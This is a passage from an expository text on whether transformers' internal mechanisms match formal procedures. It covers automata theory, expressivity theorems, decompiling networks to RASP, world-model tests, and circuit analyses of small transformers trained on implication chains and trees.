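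Moore also proved that no finite experiment rules out every other machine, because some larger machine will depart from the pattern only after the experiment ends, as Flanagan's computer did. The experimenter can do better if the number of states has a known upper limit. If a machine with n states and a machine with p states ever give different outputs, they do so on some input of at most n + p − 1 letters. To check that a box with at most four states always reports parity, it is enough to try all 32 strings of five letters, restarting the box each time. If the box might have 1,000 states, the strings have to be 1,001 letters long, and the number of such strings has 302 digits. A neural network has far more than 1,000 possible states. Even a box that passed the whole test could contain either of the two parity machines.

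### The smallest machine

In 1957, John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved a theorem that shows how much sequences can determine about a machine. The theorem is about languages. A language is any set of strings, such as all strings with an odd number of b's. A machine recognises a language if it accepts every string in the set and rejects all others.

We call two strings equivalent if, whenever we add the same letters to the end of both, the results are either both in the language or both outside it. For the language of odd strings, b and bbb are equivalent, because any further letters leave both with the same parity. The strings b and bb are not equivalent, since even with nothing added, b is in the language and bb isn't. Every string is equivalent either to b or to bb, so there are two classes.

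According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, some finite machine recognises a language if and only if the number of classes is finite. The smallest such machine has exactly one state for each class and is unique apart from the names of its states. A machine with fewer states would have to reach the same state after two strings that are not equivalent. It would then treat them alike and give a wrong answer on the continuation that separates them.

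Some languages have infinitely many classes. One such language consists of all strings with any number of a's followed by the same number of b's. No two of the strings a, aa, aaa and so on are equivalent, because each needs a different number of b's to complete it, so no finite machine recognises this language.

Someone who knew the correct answer for every possible string could therefore work out the smallest machine, but not which machine was in the box. Any larger machine for the same language splits at least one class into several states, as the four-state parity machine does, or has states that it never reaches. The box might contain a larger machine because, for example, an engineer used a standard counter that runs from 0 to 3 in binary and connected only its last digit to the display. Assuming that the box contains the smallest machine is the appeal to simplicity that Buller rejected.

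### One language, three descriptions

Computer scientists call a finite machine that answers yes or no a finite automaton. They can also specify a language with a logical formula. Consider the strings of a's, b's and c's that contain an a, somewhere after it a b, and somewhere after that a c. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, use this language to illustrate first-order logic, in which formulas can refer to positions in the string. The same language has at least three exact descriptions:

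- An automaton with four states, for "nothing yet", "a", "a then b" and "all three". It moves forward when the next letter it needs arrives, and otherwise stays where it is.
- A first-order formula: there are positions x < y < z with an a at x, a b at y and a c at z.
- A temporal-logic formula: ◇(c ∧ ◇(b ∧ ◇a)). Here ◇φ means that φ was true at some earlier position, and we evaluate the whole formula just after the end of the string.

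Each description suggests a different way to check the string cabbac. The automaton reads the six letters in order and reaches the state "all three" at the last one. The first-order formula suggests searching through the twenty ways to choose three of the six positions until you find positions 2, 3 and 6.

A natural way to evaluate the temporal formula is to start with its innermost part and work outwards. Positions 3 to 6 have an a before them. Of these, positions 3 and 4 hold a b. Positions 4 to 6 come after one of those b's, and only position 6 holds a c. That c comes before the end of the string, so the formula is true. If each step checks every position at once, the number of steps depends on the formula and not on the length of the string.

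All three descriptions define the same set of strings, so no collection of accepted and rejected strings could be evidence for one over the others as an account of the mechanism. The automaton is only the smallest machine that recognises the language, so having states and transitions doesn't make it a better candidate.

### Why parity needs more than order

The first-order formula compares positions only by their order, and formulas of this kind define exactly the star-free languages. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) defines these as the languages built from single letters, the empty string and the empty set by three operations: taking the union of two sets, placing strings from one set after strings from another, and taking all strings not in a set. They are called star-free because these operations do not include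 the star, which allows any number of repetitions.

Some languages that seem to need the star can be defined without it. The language (ab)* consists of ab repeated any number of times, but it is also the set of all strings that do not start with b, do not end with a, and contain neither aa nor bb.

Parity has no such definition. In any star-free language, once a piece of a string has occurred enough times in a row, one more copy makes no difference to whether the string is in the language, but one more b always changes the parity. A first-order formula with three nested quantifiers ("there is a position such that …") can't distinguish seven b's from eight, so it must be wrong about the parity of one of them. A formula with k nested quantifiers can't distinguish any two strings of at least 2ᵏ − 1 b's, so every formula fails on long enough strings.

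The smallest automaton shows the same thing. Repeating b moves the parity machine back and forth between two states. The automaton for (ab)* also returns to its starting state after each ab, but repeating a single string never takes it around a cycle of different states. Repeating ab brings it back to the same state each time, and repeating a makes it reject the input.

Linear temporal logic also defines exactly the star-free languages if the operator "since" is added to those of ordinary logic. "φ since ψ" is true at a position if ψ was true at some earlier position and φ was true at every position in between. Unlike ◇, "since" can pick out the immediately preceding position. For example, "false since a" is true only directly after an a, because any position in between would have to satisfy "false", which is impossible.

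### An exact theorem about transformers

Yang and colleagues proved that one idealised class of transformers recognises exactly the star-free languages. For every star-free language, some transformer in the class accepts all of its strings and rejects all others, and no transformer in the class recognises a language that is not star-free. The theorem covers strings of every length and depends on three main assumptions:

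- Attention is hard. Each head takes information from only one position, the one with the highest score, and a fixed rule breaks ties in favour of the leftmost or the rightmost.
- Masking is strict. A position can attend only to positions on one side of it, and not to itself.
- There are no position embeddings, the numbers that most transformers add to each token to mark its place. Information about order comes only from the masking.

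The proof uses a small programming language called B-RASP, whose variables are rows of true and false values, one for each position. A program can combine rows position by position or, for each position, look up a value at the first or last position that meets some condition. To mark every position that directly follows an a, for example, a program looks up the closest position to the left of each one and checks whether it holds an a. Yang and colleagues showed how to translate temporal formulas into programs and programs into transformers, and how to reverse both translations.

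Small changes to the assumptions change the class of languages a transformer can recognize. If positions can also attend to themselves, as in standard transformers, the class shrinks to the star-free languages in which doubling a letter never changes whether a string belongs. This excludes (ab)*. Adding certain wave-like position embeddings enlarges the class and lets a transformer check whether a string has an even number of letters, but it still cannot compute parity. Adding layers always enlarges the class.

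The theorem does not apply to soft attention, the weighted kind that real transformers use. Yang and colleagues defend hard attention partly by arguing that real transformers often concentrate their attention on a few positions. They also note that trained transformers fail to learn parity, even though soft-attention transformers can compute it in theory, so hard attention is the more realistic model in this respect.

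### Soft attention and rounding

In 2025, Li and Cotterell identified the class of languages that transformers with soft attention can recognise. They kept strict masking and, for the main theorem, left out position embeddings. They also assumed fixed precision, meaning that the transformer rounds every number to one of a finite set of values, as any real computer does. These transformers recognise exactly the languages that temporal logic can define with ◇ as its only temporal operator.

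This class is smaller than the star-free one because rounding limits what soft attention can do. A head that spreads its attention evenly over n positions gives each a weight of 1/n. When n is large enough, the weight rounds to zero and the head detects nothing. It could then miss an earlier *a* because there were too many *a*'s.

Li and Cotterell solved this problem with a second layer. One head attends to earlier positions where φ is true, and works as long as there aren't too many. A head in the next layer attends only to earlier positions where φ is true and the first head succeeded. The number of these positions is limited, so the second head's attention weights don't vanish. If either head detects such a position, ◇φ is true.

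No such construction lets the transformer compute "since". Without it, the transformer can recognise exactly the languages whose smallest automaton never returns to a state after leaving it. This class includes "a, then b, then c", whose automaton only moves forward, but not (ab)*, whose automaton has to alternate between a state that reads an a and one that reads a b. In Li and Cotterell's experiments, transformers trained on languages in the class were perfectly accurate on longer strings, while those trained on languages outside it consistently made errors, whatever the learning rate or random starting point.

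*Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) identifies the exact fragment of temporal logic that transformers can express when their heads attend only to nearby positions, and another for transformers that mix these with ordinary heads. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) shows that transformers with hard attention can express all of temporal logic if ties are broken in favour of the rightmost position, but less if they are broken in favour of the leftmost.

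The treatment of rounding also affects which logic matches a transformer. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) too studies transformers with fixed precision, but exempts numbers that grow or shrink in proportion to the length of the string. Weights of 1/n then never round to zero, so a head can compare how often two symbols have occurred, and the matching logic includes counting.

Majority, the task of deciding whether more than half the symbols in a string are 1s, tests which assumption is more realistic. No finite automaton can do this for every string, because one symbol's lead over the other can grow without limit and strings with different leads belong to different Myhill–Nerode classes. Majority is therefore outside both the star-free class and Li and Cotterell's. Yet in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers that learned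 majority and handled longer strings than they were trained on. This doesn't contradict Li and Cotterell's theorem, which is about strings of every length. The test strings were probably too short for the weights to round to zero.

Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of what transformers can do, and none fitted all the results. Predictions that a task would be hard were right more often than predictions that it would be easy. But a theory can correctly predict a network's success or failure and still give the wrong explanation. For example, several theories say that transformers can't express parity. The transformers in the experiments failed to fit even the parity strings they were trained on, which suggested to Altabaa and colleagues that the obstacle was the training process.

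### Two networks for one language

A theorem about a class of transformers doesn't identify the algorithm that a particular one uses. An example uses the language of strings of a's and b's in which a b appears somewhere after an a, with an end marker added to each string. Two hard-attention transformers could recognise this language as follows.

In both networks, the first layer marks every position that has an a before it. At the end marker, the second layer of the first network checks whether any b is marked, while that of the second network finds the last b and checks whether it is marked. Each network accepts the string if its check succeeds. Both methods are correct, because if any b comes after an a, the last b does too. The networks have the same number of layers, recognise the same language and belong to the same class. The formula ◇(b ∧ ◇a) describes the answers of both, but its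 steps resemble only those of the first network.

An intervention distinguishes the two networks. If both are given the string abb and the mark on the last b is erased after the first layer, the first network still finds a mark on the other b and accepts the string. The second checks only the last b, so it rejects the string.

A trained transformer might use either method, or neither. The proofs construct a suitable network by hand, and as Altabaa and colleagues point out, training is not guaranteed to find it. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) gives the example of the flip-flop language, whose strings contain instructions to write, ignore or read a single bit, and each read must return the bit most recently written. B-RASP can express this language, so some hard-attention transformer recognises it, but real transformers do not learn it efficiently.

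Which logic to use is also partly a matter of choice. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) compares Li and Cotterell's past-only logic with one that can count up to a fixed number. Both define the same languages, but the past-only logic can need exponentially longer formulas. To require at least 1,000 a's, for example, a counting formula needs only the number 1,000, while a past-only formula needs a thousand nested ◇'s. The paper suggests that the counting logic may be closer to what transformers do. This may be right, but we can't tell from which languages transformers recognise, since both logics define the same ones.

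### Compiling and decompiling networks

Researchers can avoid uncertainty about a network's algorithm by building the network from an algorithm they already know. B-RASP is a version of RASP, a programming language that Gail Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 around the operations of a transformer. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues introduced Tracr, a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. A compiled network needs no training, and its designers know which internal numbers represent which variables of the program. They therefore have evidence beyond the network's outputs that the program describes its mechanism.

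Compiled networks are therefore useful for testing interpretation methods. A researcher could compile the two networks for "a before b", apply a method to each, and check whether it recovers two different programs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes one collection of 121 RASP programs written by GPT-4 and another of 86 programs with their compiled transformers. Because the weights of compiled networks look unlike those of trained ones, a method that works on compiled networks might fail on trained ones. The paper therefore converts its compiled transformers into versions whose weights are distributed more like those of trained networks.

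In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) work in the opposite direction, from a trained network to a program. They first rewrite the whole transformer as a program in their own dialect of RASP. If layer normalisation, a step in each layer, can be replaced by a simpler linear operation, the program gives exactly the same outputs as the network, and the network's internal states can be recovered from the program's variables. The program then describes the mechanism faithfully, but it can be exponentially larger than the network, which makes it too large to read.

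The second stage makes the program readable. Huang and colleagues remove parts of it, keep the removals that barely affect the output, and replace learned operations with simple standard ones where they can. They accept the result if its predictions match the original model's on at least 90% of inputs. When a small transformer also worked on longer strings than those in training, they often found a short program for it. One program for majority compares how often each symbol has occurred, and another copies a string by finding the previous occurrence of the current symbol and looking at what came next.

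This is better evidence about mechanism than a formula fitted to the answers, because each line of the program comes from parts of the network that were tested to see whether they mattered. Because the threshold is 90%, the network may still do something else on the remaining inputs. The method also failed on models that did not generalise to longer strings, and Huang and colleagues suggest that those models rely on more tangled mechanisms. But the method's simplification of layer normalisation tends to hold for models that do generalise, so some of the failures may come from the method.

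### Taxi routes without a map

Nobody knows what program most trained models run, but researchers sometimes know the finite machine behind the training data. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses one such machine, the street map of Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each state is a pair of intersections, a taxi's current position and its destination, and each letter is a compass direction.

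Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between intersections in three ways: the shortest path, the shortest path after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic, and a random walk. They trained transformers on each kind of route to predict the next direction. For new pairs of start and end points, the transformers produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path in 97% of cases.

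A model that is nearly always right about which turns are possible next may still be far from having learned the map, although a model that never made a mistake would allow exactly the routes that the map allows. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A model that picks a column at random, without any record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

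The Myhill–Nerode theorem suggests a harder test, since two states may differ only in what they allow many steps later. Vafa and colleagues made two kinds of comparison. For compression, they took two routes to the same state and checked whether the model allowed the same continuations after both. A pair scores one if it did and zero otherwise. For distinction, they took routes to different states and looked at the shortest continuations possible from one but not the other. Recall is the share of these real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the differences the model makes that are real.

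| Routes used in training | Next turn is valid | Location decoded from internal state | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The figures for valid turns are rounded, and no model was perfect. The second column of figures comes from a probe, a simple model that Vafa and colleagues trained to read the taxi's location from the transformer's last layer. The probe succeeded 99% of the time for the random-walk model. That model still treated two routes to the same state differently in half of the cases, so a network can contain information about the taxi's location without using it consistently.

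The low scores of the first two models are harder to interpret. The map allows any legal route, but these models were trained only on efficient ones. Vafa and colleagues treated a continuation as allowed only if every step had a probability above 1%, so a model that gives almost no probability to a pointless detour counts as rejecting a legal route, even though it may have learned its training data well. The random-walk model is a fairer test, and its compression score is the most convincing evidence that a transformer can produce excellent directions without a coherent map.

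Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. The random-walk model's map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. To check whether a few errors could have produced these streets, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

Vafa and colleagues tested the practical effect by replacing some of each model's turns with other legal turns chosen at random. With 1% of turns replaced, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and with 10% replaced it fell to 8%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time with half its turns replaced, and 74% with three-quarters replaced. Part of this difference must come from training, since only the random-walk model was trained on routes that continued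 from unusual places.

The same tests gave similar results in other domains. A transformer trained on tournament games of the board game Othello often treated identical positions differently if they came from different openings, while one trained on synthetic games did well. Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution but scored only 0.21 on compression. Vafa and colleagues write that no model scored above 40% on this measure, but their table gives 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 (110B). These language models are now several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

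The two metrics use only a model's outputs, so a high score would not show which machine is inside. Both parity machines would get perfect scores, since the four-state machine allows the same continuations from 0 as from 2. A low score is more informative because it rules out both the intended machine and every larger machine that gives the same outputs.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, which it did accurately, and then trained it further to predict the forces acting on them. Newton's law of gravitation explains both, so a model that had used the law to predict the orbits should have adapted easily. The forces the transformer predicted did not follow the law. This suggests that it had predicted the orbits in some other way, though it may have encoded something of the law that the further training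 failed to draw on.

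## Small transformers trained on implication chains and trees

Vafa and colleagues found that a transformer can give excellent taxi directions without a coherent map. Similarly, a network trained on logic problems can give almost perfect answers by relying on cues that tend to accompany the right answer. More recently, researchers have trained very small transformers on implication chains and trees, and traced how these networks reach their answers.

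### Guessing from the number of rules

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained the language model BERT on simple logic problems. BERT dates from 2018 and is tiny by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show what language models can do now. It is still a clear example of how a statistical shortcut can match a logic's answers on a test set.

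Each problem listed facts such as "Alice is happy" and rules such as "if happy and cautious, then sad", and the task was to decide whether another fact followed. The problems used 5 to 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules, and needed at most six steps of reasoning. BERT had the capacity to solve them all. When Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand so that each layer after the first carried out one round of forward chaining, it solved every problem of up to ten steps.

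They then trained BERT in the usual way, on problems generated by two methods. In the "rules first" method, they picked facts and rules at random and worked out the answer. In the "answers first" method, they decided at random which statements were true and then picked facts and rules that fitted. Either method can produce any problem in the range, so a network that had learned the logic would do well on problems from both.

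| Trained on | Tested on | No steps | Three steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 54.2% | 69.2% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

A network trained on a mixture of the two did well on both kinds of problem. But on a slightly different set with more alternative proofs, its accuracy on six-step problems was 55.2%, little better than chance.

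The networks could use the number of rules as a cue. Classical logic is monotonic, so adding a rule can make new conclusions follow but never removes one. Problems with more rules therefore tend to have the answer "yes" more often. In the rules-first data, the answer was yes for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of problems with 80, so a network could get most of the 80-rule problems right by always answering yes.

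To test whether BERT used this cue, Zhang and colleagues made a balanced set in which the number of rules gave almost no information about the answer. On six-step problems, the rules-first network's accuracy fell from 95.5% on the original set to 88.3% on the balanced one. It probably did rely on the cue, because the accuracy of a network trained on balanced data fell much less, from 97.0% to 94.4%. But since that network also did worse on the balanced set, the balanced problems may be harder, and the paper's claim that only the use of the cue can explain the fall is slightly too strong. Training on balanced data also raised accuracy on six-step answers-first problems from 57.3% to 68.1%.

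The remaining errors suggest there were other cues. The number of facts and the average number of conditions per rule also correlate with the answer, and combinations of cues are harder to remove. For one combination of values, Zhang and colleagues estimated that balancing the number of facts would require generating at least 5.5 times as many problems, and balancing three cues together would require at least 55.6 times as many.

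### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

In 1988, Pylyshyn and the philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that people who understand "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John". They called this property systematicity and argued that people have it because their mental representations are built from reusable parts. A speaker of Evans's language with one state for each word would have such representations, while a speaker who had memorized a hundred sentences would not.

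In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) distinguish behavioural systematicity, a pattern in what a system can do, from representational systematicity, a property of its internal states. They argue that most tests of neural networks measure only the behavioural kind, although Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about representations.

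Passing a test is weak evidence of systematic representations if a shortcut would also work. Vegner and colleagues give the example of psychologists who had animals match pairs of items to test whether they understand "same" and "different". Some animals solved the task by responding to how varied the items were. BERT's score on the rules-first test is weak evidence for the same reason. Success on a task with no shortcut is stronger evidence, but researchers still have to look inside the network to confirm what it represents.

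Failure can be ambiguous too, since a network may have the right representations and not use them. In one experiment that Vegner and colleagues describe, researchers could decode a task's underlying variables from a transformer's internal states, but the transformer did not use them on unfamiliar combinations.

BERT's failures show that classical logic does not exactly describe its answers to all the problems, but BERT could still have applied rules to some of them. The rules-first network scored at least 99.3% on answers-first problems that needed two steps or fewer, so it may have reasoned correctly on short problems and guessed on longer ones.

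### Five implications and a question

Maltoni and Ferrara (2026), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, trained a transformer small enough for them to trace almost every step. Each prompt gives five implications between letters and asks whether another implication follows from them. The model has to write out the chain that starts from the first letter of the question, fill any unused places with blanks, and end with 1 for yes or 0 for no. Here are two examples:

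- The rules are C → D, A → B, B → C, E → F and D → E. Does A → F follow? The correct output is A → B, B → C, C → D, D → E, E → F, then 1.
- The rules are E → F, C → K, B → C, A → B and D → E. Does A → F follow? The correct output is A → B, B → C, C → K, two blanks, then 0.

Apart from the order of the rules, the examples differ only in whether C leads to D or to K.

The model has two layers with one attention head each, and lacks the feed-forward networks that a standard transformer has between its attention layers. Maltoni and Ferrara trained it on 3,072 examples and tested it on another 1,024. It got essentially all the test examples right, with an output counted as correct only if every token was. Memorization can't explain this, because there are about 469 billion possible negative examples. But only about a fifth of the training runs succeeded within 250 passes through the data, and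 the analysis covers only networks that succeeded.

### Induction heads

The model applies rules with induction heads, a mechanism that *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes in language models. If a text contains "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" a more likely next word because "sat" followed "cat" earlier. It does this for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so it isn't recalling common phrases.

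The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "sat" also holds "cat". When the text reaches "cat" again, the induction head in the later layer attends to the position that holds the copied "cat" and copies "sat" forward.

In a list of implications, completing a repeated pattern amounts to applying a rule. If "A → B" appears in the prompt and the model has just written "A →", the pattern continues with B. Maltoni and Ferrara found that the two-layer model builds the whole chain from operations of this kind. In the positive example, it works as follows:

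1. At the start of the output, the model copies A, the first letter of the question.
2. To complete the rule, the first layer copies the left letter of each implication in the prompt to the position of its right letter, so the B in "A → B" also holds A. It also copies the A that the model has just written to the arrow after it. At that arrow, the second layer searches for a position that holds A, finds B and copies it.
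3. To chain to the next rule, the first layer copies B to the comma after it. The second layer searches for B among the left-hand letters in the prompt, finds it in "B → C" and copies it. The next implication therefore starts with B.
4. The model alternates between completing and chaining until it has written E → F.
5. To decide the answer, the first layer copies F from the end of the question to the last position before the answer. The second layer looks for F among the right-hand letters of the written chain, finds it, and the model writes 1.

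In the negative example, no rule starts with K, so the model leaves the last two places blank. The right-hand letters it has written are B, C and K. F is not among them, so the answer is 0.

### Evidence for the circuit

Maltoni and Ferrara checked their explanation on 4,096 new examples. On average, the expected position received 99.2% of the attention in the search that completes a rule and 99.8% in the search that chains to the next rule. They also converted the internal numbers back into letters to see what the head searched for, matched and copied. The expected letter nearly always ranked first.

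The evidence comes from reading the model's internal states without changing them. This would be a serious weakness in a large network, which may contain information it never uses. It matters less here, because information can move between positions only through the two attention heads. If nearly all of a head's attention falls on one position, nearly everything it copies comes from there. Overwriting a copied letter to see whether the output changes would still be a stronger test.

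A researcher could also test the circuit by editing the text the model has written. Suppose someone changes "A → B," to "A → D," in the positive example. If the explanation is right, the model should continue with D → E, even though A → D is not one of the rules. Because the final decision step only checks for F in the written chain, inserting a false implication that ends in F should make the model wrongly answer 1.

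The model's training history provides the kind of evidence Evans would have wanted. In one run, after 50 passes through the data, the model wrote every chain correctly but gave the right final answer only 54.7% of the time. The mechanism for the final decision developed over roughly the next 15 passes. This delay suggests that separate mechanisms write the chain and decide the answer.

The circuit covers only problems in which each letter starts at most one rule, so the model never has to choose between rules. The original A-to-F problem also has five implications, but three start from A. At "A →", the search would match B, E and F at once, and the training doesn't determine which one the model would write.

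### Climbing a tree inside the layers

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) studied a task that is harder to solve by writing one step at a time. The prompt lists the connections in a tree of 16 nodes, each with at most two children. It then names a goal, which is a leaf (a node without children), and the root at the top of the tree. The model has to write the path from the root to the goal.

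In an example from Maltoni and Ferrara, the root is 4, the goal is 9 and the path is 4, 8, 2, 5, 9. Node 4 also leads to 13, and node 8 also leads to 11. To choose 8 rather than 13, the model has to find which branch contains 9, so it must do most of the search before it writes a node. Working upwards from 9 is easier because each node has only one parent.

Brinkmann and colleagues found that their six-layer model works up the tree from the goal. The first layer copies the goal, 9, to the last position in the prompt, and copies each parent in the list to the position of its child. The second layer finds the connection that ends in 9 and copies its parent, 5. The next three layers find 2, 8 and 4 in the same way. The model can then write 8, the node below 4 on this path. Brinkmann and colleagues call the attention heads that move up the tree deduction heads. They resemble induction heads but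 retrieve what came before a match instead of what came after it.

The model therefore finds the path in one order and writes it in reverse. An observer who saw only the output 4, 8, 2, 5, 9 might conclude that the model had worked down from the root.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this explanation with causal scrubbing, a form of activation patching that swaps internal states which should mean the same thing. If the third layer's head contributes only "the node two steps above the goal is 2", its output in one tree should work equally well in any other tree where that is true. These swaps left performance almost unchanged for paths of up to five steps. A head that did nothing would also pass this test, so the result needs other support. Some comes from the fact that the heads attend to the expected connections.

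The model has six layers but can climb only five levels, because the first layer prepares the information. Paths can have up to 15 steps. On paths longer than five steps, the model also climbs from other nodes and stores the results at positions, such as commas, that hold no information it still needs. Suppose it has worked back from the goal G to C and then to B, and at another position it has already worked back from B to E and then to A. By merging these two pieces, the model gets from B to A in one move.

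The model starts climbing from these other nodes before it has read the goal. The starting node depends largely on the comma's position, and for one position it is usually node 6. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the stored pieces with pieces from other trees, the model's predictions hardly changed for paths of up to five steps but changed considerably for longer ones. So the model uses the pieces, but they don't fully account for its predictions.

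Part of the remainder comes from a simple heuristic in the last two layers, which favour children of the current node that have children of their own. This works well on long paths, because a 16-node tree with a long path has few nodes left for side branches. A 15-step path includes every node, so there are no branches to choose between.

### Covering more distance in each layer

Some transformers work mainly by merging paths. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers to find the next step towards a goal in networks of one-way connections, a task equivalent to proving one statement from another by a chain of implications. Their analysis suggests that the transformer records, for every node at once, the other nodes reachable from it, and that each layer merges these records.

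In the A-to-F problem, this would mean working on all thirty questions at once. The rules show directly that A leads to B, B to C and C to D. One round of merging would establish that A leads to C and B to D, and a second that A leads to D. If each layer doubles the length of the longest chain, a few layers are enough for a very long chain.

Theoretical work supports this possibility. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a construction in which each layer doubles the distance covered. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that a simplified transformer with L layers can identify which nodes are connected if no two connected nodes are more than 3ᴸ steps apart (nine steps for two layers).

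Whether a network learns such a method depends on its training examples. Ye and colleagues show that examples within the limit push the network towards the general method, and examples beyond it towards a shortcut based on how many connections each node has. Saparov and colleagues found that random examples rarely required a long search, and a network trained on them failed on problems that did. A network trained on carefully balanced examples was almost always right. One trained on searches of up to 12 steps could also solve problems that needed 13 or 14, but no more.

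### Writing the steps or computing them in the layers

Maltoni and Ferrara call reasoning horizontal if the model writes out intermediate steps and uses them to produce the next ones, and vertical if the steps take place in successive layers before the model writes a token. *Understanding the Language Model to Solve the Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Problem* (2024) makes a similar distinction and shows that a two-layer transformer can reason through any number of steps if it writes them out, because each new token gives it another place to store a result.

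Maltoni and Ferrara compared the two kinds of reasoning by training networks on both the implication task and the tree task, with different outputs. In the yes-or-no version of the tree task, they removed a connection and asked whether the root still led to the goal.

| Task | Layers | Output in training | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implications | 2 | The chain, then yes or no | About 100% |
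| Implications | 6 | Yes or no only | Close to chance |
| Tree | 6 | Path from root to goal | 99.9% |
| Tree | 2 | Path from root to goal | 54% |
| Tree | 2 | Path from goal to root | 99.7% |
| Tree | 6 | Yes or no only | About 50–60% |

The two-layer results for the tree show that writing out steps helps only if the model can work them out in the order it has to write them. Each step from goal to root takes a single search for a parent, but even the first step from root to goal may require searching the whole path. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer that avoids this problem by first writing the path from goal to root and then reversing it.

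The six-layer model also benefited from training on complete paths, though for a different reason. It first learned to predict the last nodes of a path, which are close to the goal and easy to predict. It also learned short paths before most longer ones. Maltoni and Ferrara argue that the written paths helped the model learn, from easy cases to harder ones, a search that it carries out in its layers.

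Networks trained only on yes-or-no answers had no such help. On the implication task, the six-layer network memorized its 150,000 training examples and did no better than guessing on new ones. It had enough layers to follow a five-step chain internally, so it could have represented a solution but did not learn one.

In an earlier version of the implication task, a network trained only on yes-or-no answers did succeed, but it had learned to count letters. Every positive example in that version had a complete five-step chain with six different letters, while negative examples had a seventh letter that broke the chain. If the network counted correctly every time, its answers would match classical logic on every problem in that range without the network ever applying an inference rule.

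The original tree data contained a shortcut too. Maltoni and Ferrara noticed that when a parent was not on the correct path, its child always had a higher number. A connection from a higher number to a lower one therefore showed that the parent was on the path. The yes-or-no network reached 80–90% accuracy with this shortcut and fell to the level in the table once they removed it. The six-layer network that writes the path still reached 99.9% without the shortcut, and they confirmed Brinkmann and colleagues' account of how it works.

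### Where the circuits match a proof procedure

Within its narrow range, the two-layer model carries out a form of forward chaining. Each implication it writes corresponds to one application of a rule, and the next step depends on the letter it has just derived. The model therefore matches forward chaining more closely than weak equivalence requires. The match holds at the level of whole implications, because the model compares a letter with all five rules at once. Finding the rule that starts with B is a single operation, as it is for Pylyshyn's machine that fetches items by name.

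The evidence for this procedure comes from the order of the letters and the attention used to produce them. The length of the output provides no evidence, because a one-step chain produces as many tokens as a five-step chain, with blanks filling the unused places.

The six-layer model chains backward from the goal on paths of up to five steps. On longer paths, it combines this with backward steps from other nodes and a heuristic for choosing among child nodes. "It finds the path from root to goal" describes its answers almost exactly at every length, but "it chains backward from the goal" fully describes the mechanism only for short paths. Brinkmann and colleagues mostly studied prompts that list the connections from the leaves up to the root. They report that the model seems to use similar mechanisms for other orders, with some variation in where it stores information.

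Neither study shows that the network can handle symbols in unfamiliar roles. Vegner and colleagues define weak systematicity as the ability to handle new combinations of words when each word has appeared in the same position during training. The test of the two-layer model seems to require only this, since the training examples were a random sample in which any of the 20 letters could appear on either side of a rule. A harder test would use a letter on the right-hand side of a rule after keeping it off that side throughout training.

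Large language models may not use the same circuits. Maltoni and Ferrara chose a rigid format with rules at fixed positions, and their method of decoding internal states works well partly because the network is so shallow. Brinkmann and colleagues cite evidence that small changes in a network's settings or starting weights can lead it to learn a different algorithm for the same task. Induction heads do occur in large models, but Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence about them only in small models. Their evidence that these heads account for most of a large model's ability to learn from its prompt was mainly correlational. Researchers therefore have to look for the circuit in a pretrained language model to find out whether it chains implications in either of these ways.

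## Language models answering propositional and syllogistic problems

Pretrained language models learn mainly from text that people wrote, so their mistakes in logic may resemble people's. Psychologists have long studied such mistakes with syllogisms, in which two premises relate three terms. For example, if all bakers are artists and some bakers are chemists, then some artists are chemists. Each premise takes one of four forms ("all", "no", "some" or "some are not"), and its two terms can come in either order, which gives 64 pairs of premises. Of these, 27 imply a conclusion about the two terms that the premises don't link directly, and the other 37 don't.

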